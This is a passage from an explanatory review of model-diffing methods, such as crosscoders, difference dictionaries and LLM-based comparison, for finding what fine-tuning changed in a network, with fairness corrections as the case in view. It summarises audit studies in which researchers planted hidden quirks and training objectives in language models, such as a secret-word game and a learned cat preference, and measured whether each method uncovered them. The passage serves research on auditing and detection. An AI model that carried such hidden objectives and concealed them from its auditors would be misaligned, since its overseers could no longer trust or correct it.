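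Kassem and colleagues' test is broader but doesn't include a difference dictionary or an adapter, so no test compares all three designs. The researchers also knew what they had planted when they judged the features. As a partial check, they gave a language model the steered answers and the most activating texts without telling it what had changed. The model inferred the secret-word game perfectly but had more trouble with a preference for cats that the network had learned from lists of numbers.

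Success also depends on how researchers plant the change. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 networks to each show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and kept each quirk about equally strong across training methods. They found little valid signal from sparse autoencoders and left them out of the main comparison. Another tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these networks, but only 16.3% of the time in networks that had learned the quirk by imitating another network's answers. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the network's ordinary training.

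Applying a fairness penalty across a large and varied dataset probably resembles that last case more than it resembles training on a few thousand documents about cakes. Delta-Crosscoder's ten out of ten may therefore overstate how well it would work on a fairness correction.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the answers of an ordinary network with those of one trained to assume that its user is female. This was the planted change most closely related to fairness, and neither a method based on sparse autoencoders nor one based on a language model detected it. Both methods found real differences, but these were side effects of the training. For example, only the language-model method detected that the answers were much shorter. Comparing answers can miss changes that rarely appear in the text. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the logits for every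 possible next token, and it found hidden training objectives in harder tests where an earlier method had failed.

### A real difference, an effect and a correct name

Suppose an analyst reports that a fairness correction changed some predictions by weakening a feature called "female nurse". The analyst is making three claims, and each could be false even if the other two are true.

One claim is that the feature differs between f and g. The ratio used by Minder and colleagues tests this for features that seem new. Comparing two identical networks shows how much difference a method measures when there is none. When Kassem and colleagues did this, every reserved feature's share of the combined length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. As with surrogate trees, a stricter control would be a network trained further on the same data without the fairness objective.

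New text can also make a feature seem new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a way to separate this effect from that of fine-tuning. The analyst continues training a dictionary on f with the fine-tuning text, then on g with the original text, and finally on g with the fine-tuning text. Only features that first appear in the last stage are likely to come from fine-tuning.

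Another claim is that the difference affects predictions. This requires an intervention, much like removing a concept from COMMOD. Minder and colleagues added a chosen set of features to f's activation,

h_f + Σ (chosen) z_j · q_j

and ran the result through g's remaining layers. They then measured how far the output still was from g's. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected features that looked most specific to the chat version closed 50% of the gap at the start, and the other half closed 6%. The part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also mattered. Over whole responses, it carried at least as much of the difference as the features did, so a list of features would have been a seriously incomplete explanation.

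*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead replaces g's activation with f's along one direction, and compares the effect with that of 64 randomly sampled activation differences. An analyst could do the same for a corrected classifier and record how many prediction changes disappear, for which people, and how the p-rule changes. If a feature differs greatly between f and g but replacing it restores none of the old predictions, it doesn't explain the prediction changes.

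The remaining claim is that the feature's name is right. Analysts usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, and those can be unrepresentative. Hu and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions scored 0.82 to 0.84 for the texts with the strongest activation but only 0.69 to 0.73 for typical ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

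Interventions can also show that a feature is badly named. In Kassem and colleagues' network with a preference for cats, one feature responded to cat words and number patterns. When the researchers added it to the original network, the outputs expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well, so "likes cats" would have been too narrow a name. Similarly, a feature named "female nurse" might respond to women's first names regardless of occupation, or carry leaked information about something else.

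### What researchers have tried on fairness corrections

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* is the only study in this section that looked inside networks before and after training meant to reduce bias. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied four debiasing methods to the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They trained a small classifier to predict a person's gender from the activations for that person's biography, and they scored the activations as revealing more about gender when the classifier needed fewer examples to learn.

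Some methods made the outputs less biased by the usual tests while increasing the gender information inside the network. An analyst who compared only the amount of gender information in f and g could therefore conclude that such a correction had failed. But the study measured one known attribute and didn't learn a dictionary, so it can't show which other concepts changed or whether they altered any predictions.

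Khayatan and colleagues reduced gendered language without further training. The crosscoder, difference dictionary and adapter studies examined chat training, planted behaviours, reasoning and differences between unrelated models. These studies show that an analyst could apply the methods to a fairness correction, but not how well they would work.

The occupation classifier from the previous section would make a good first test because researchers corrected it by switching off 55 known features. An analyst could compare the classifier before and after the correction without seeing the list of features, then count how many of the 55 each kind of dictionary finds. Switching off whole features is probably easier to detect than fine-tuning, so a method that failed this test would be a poor choice for harder cases.
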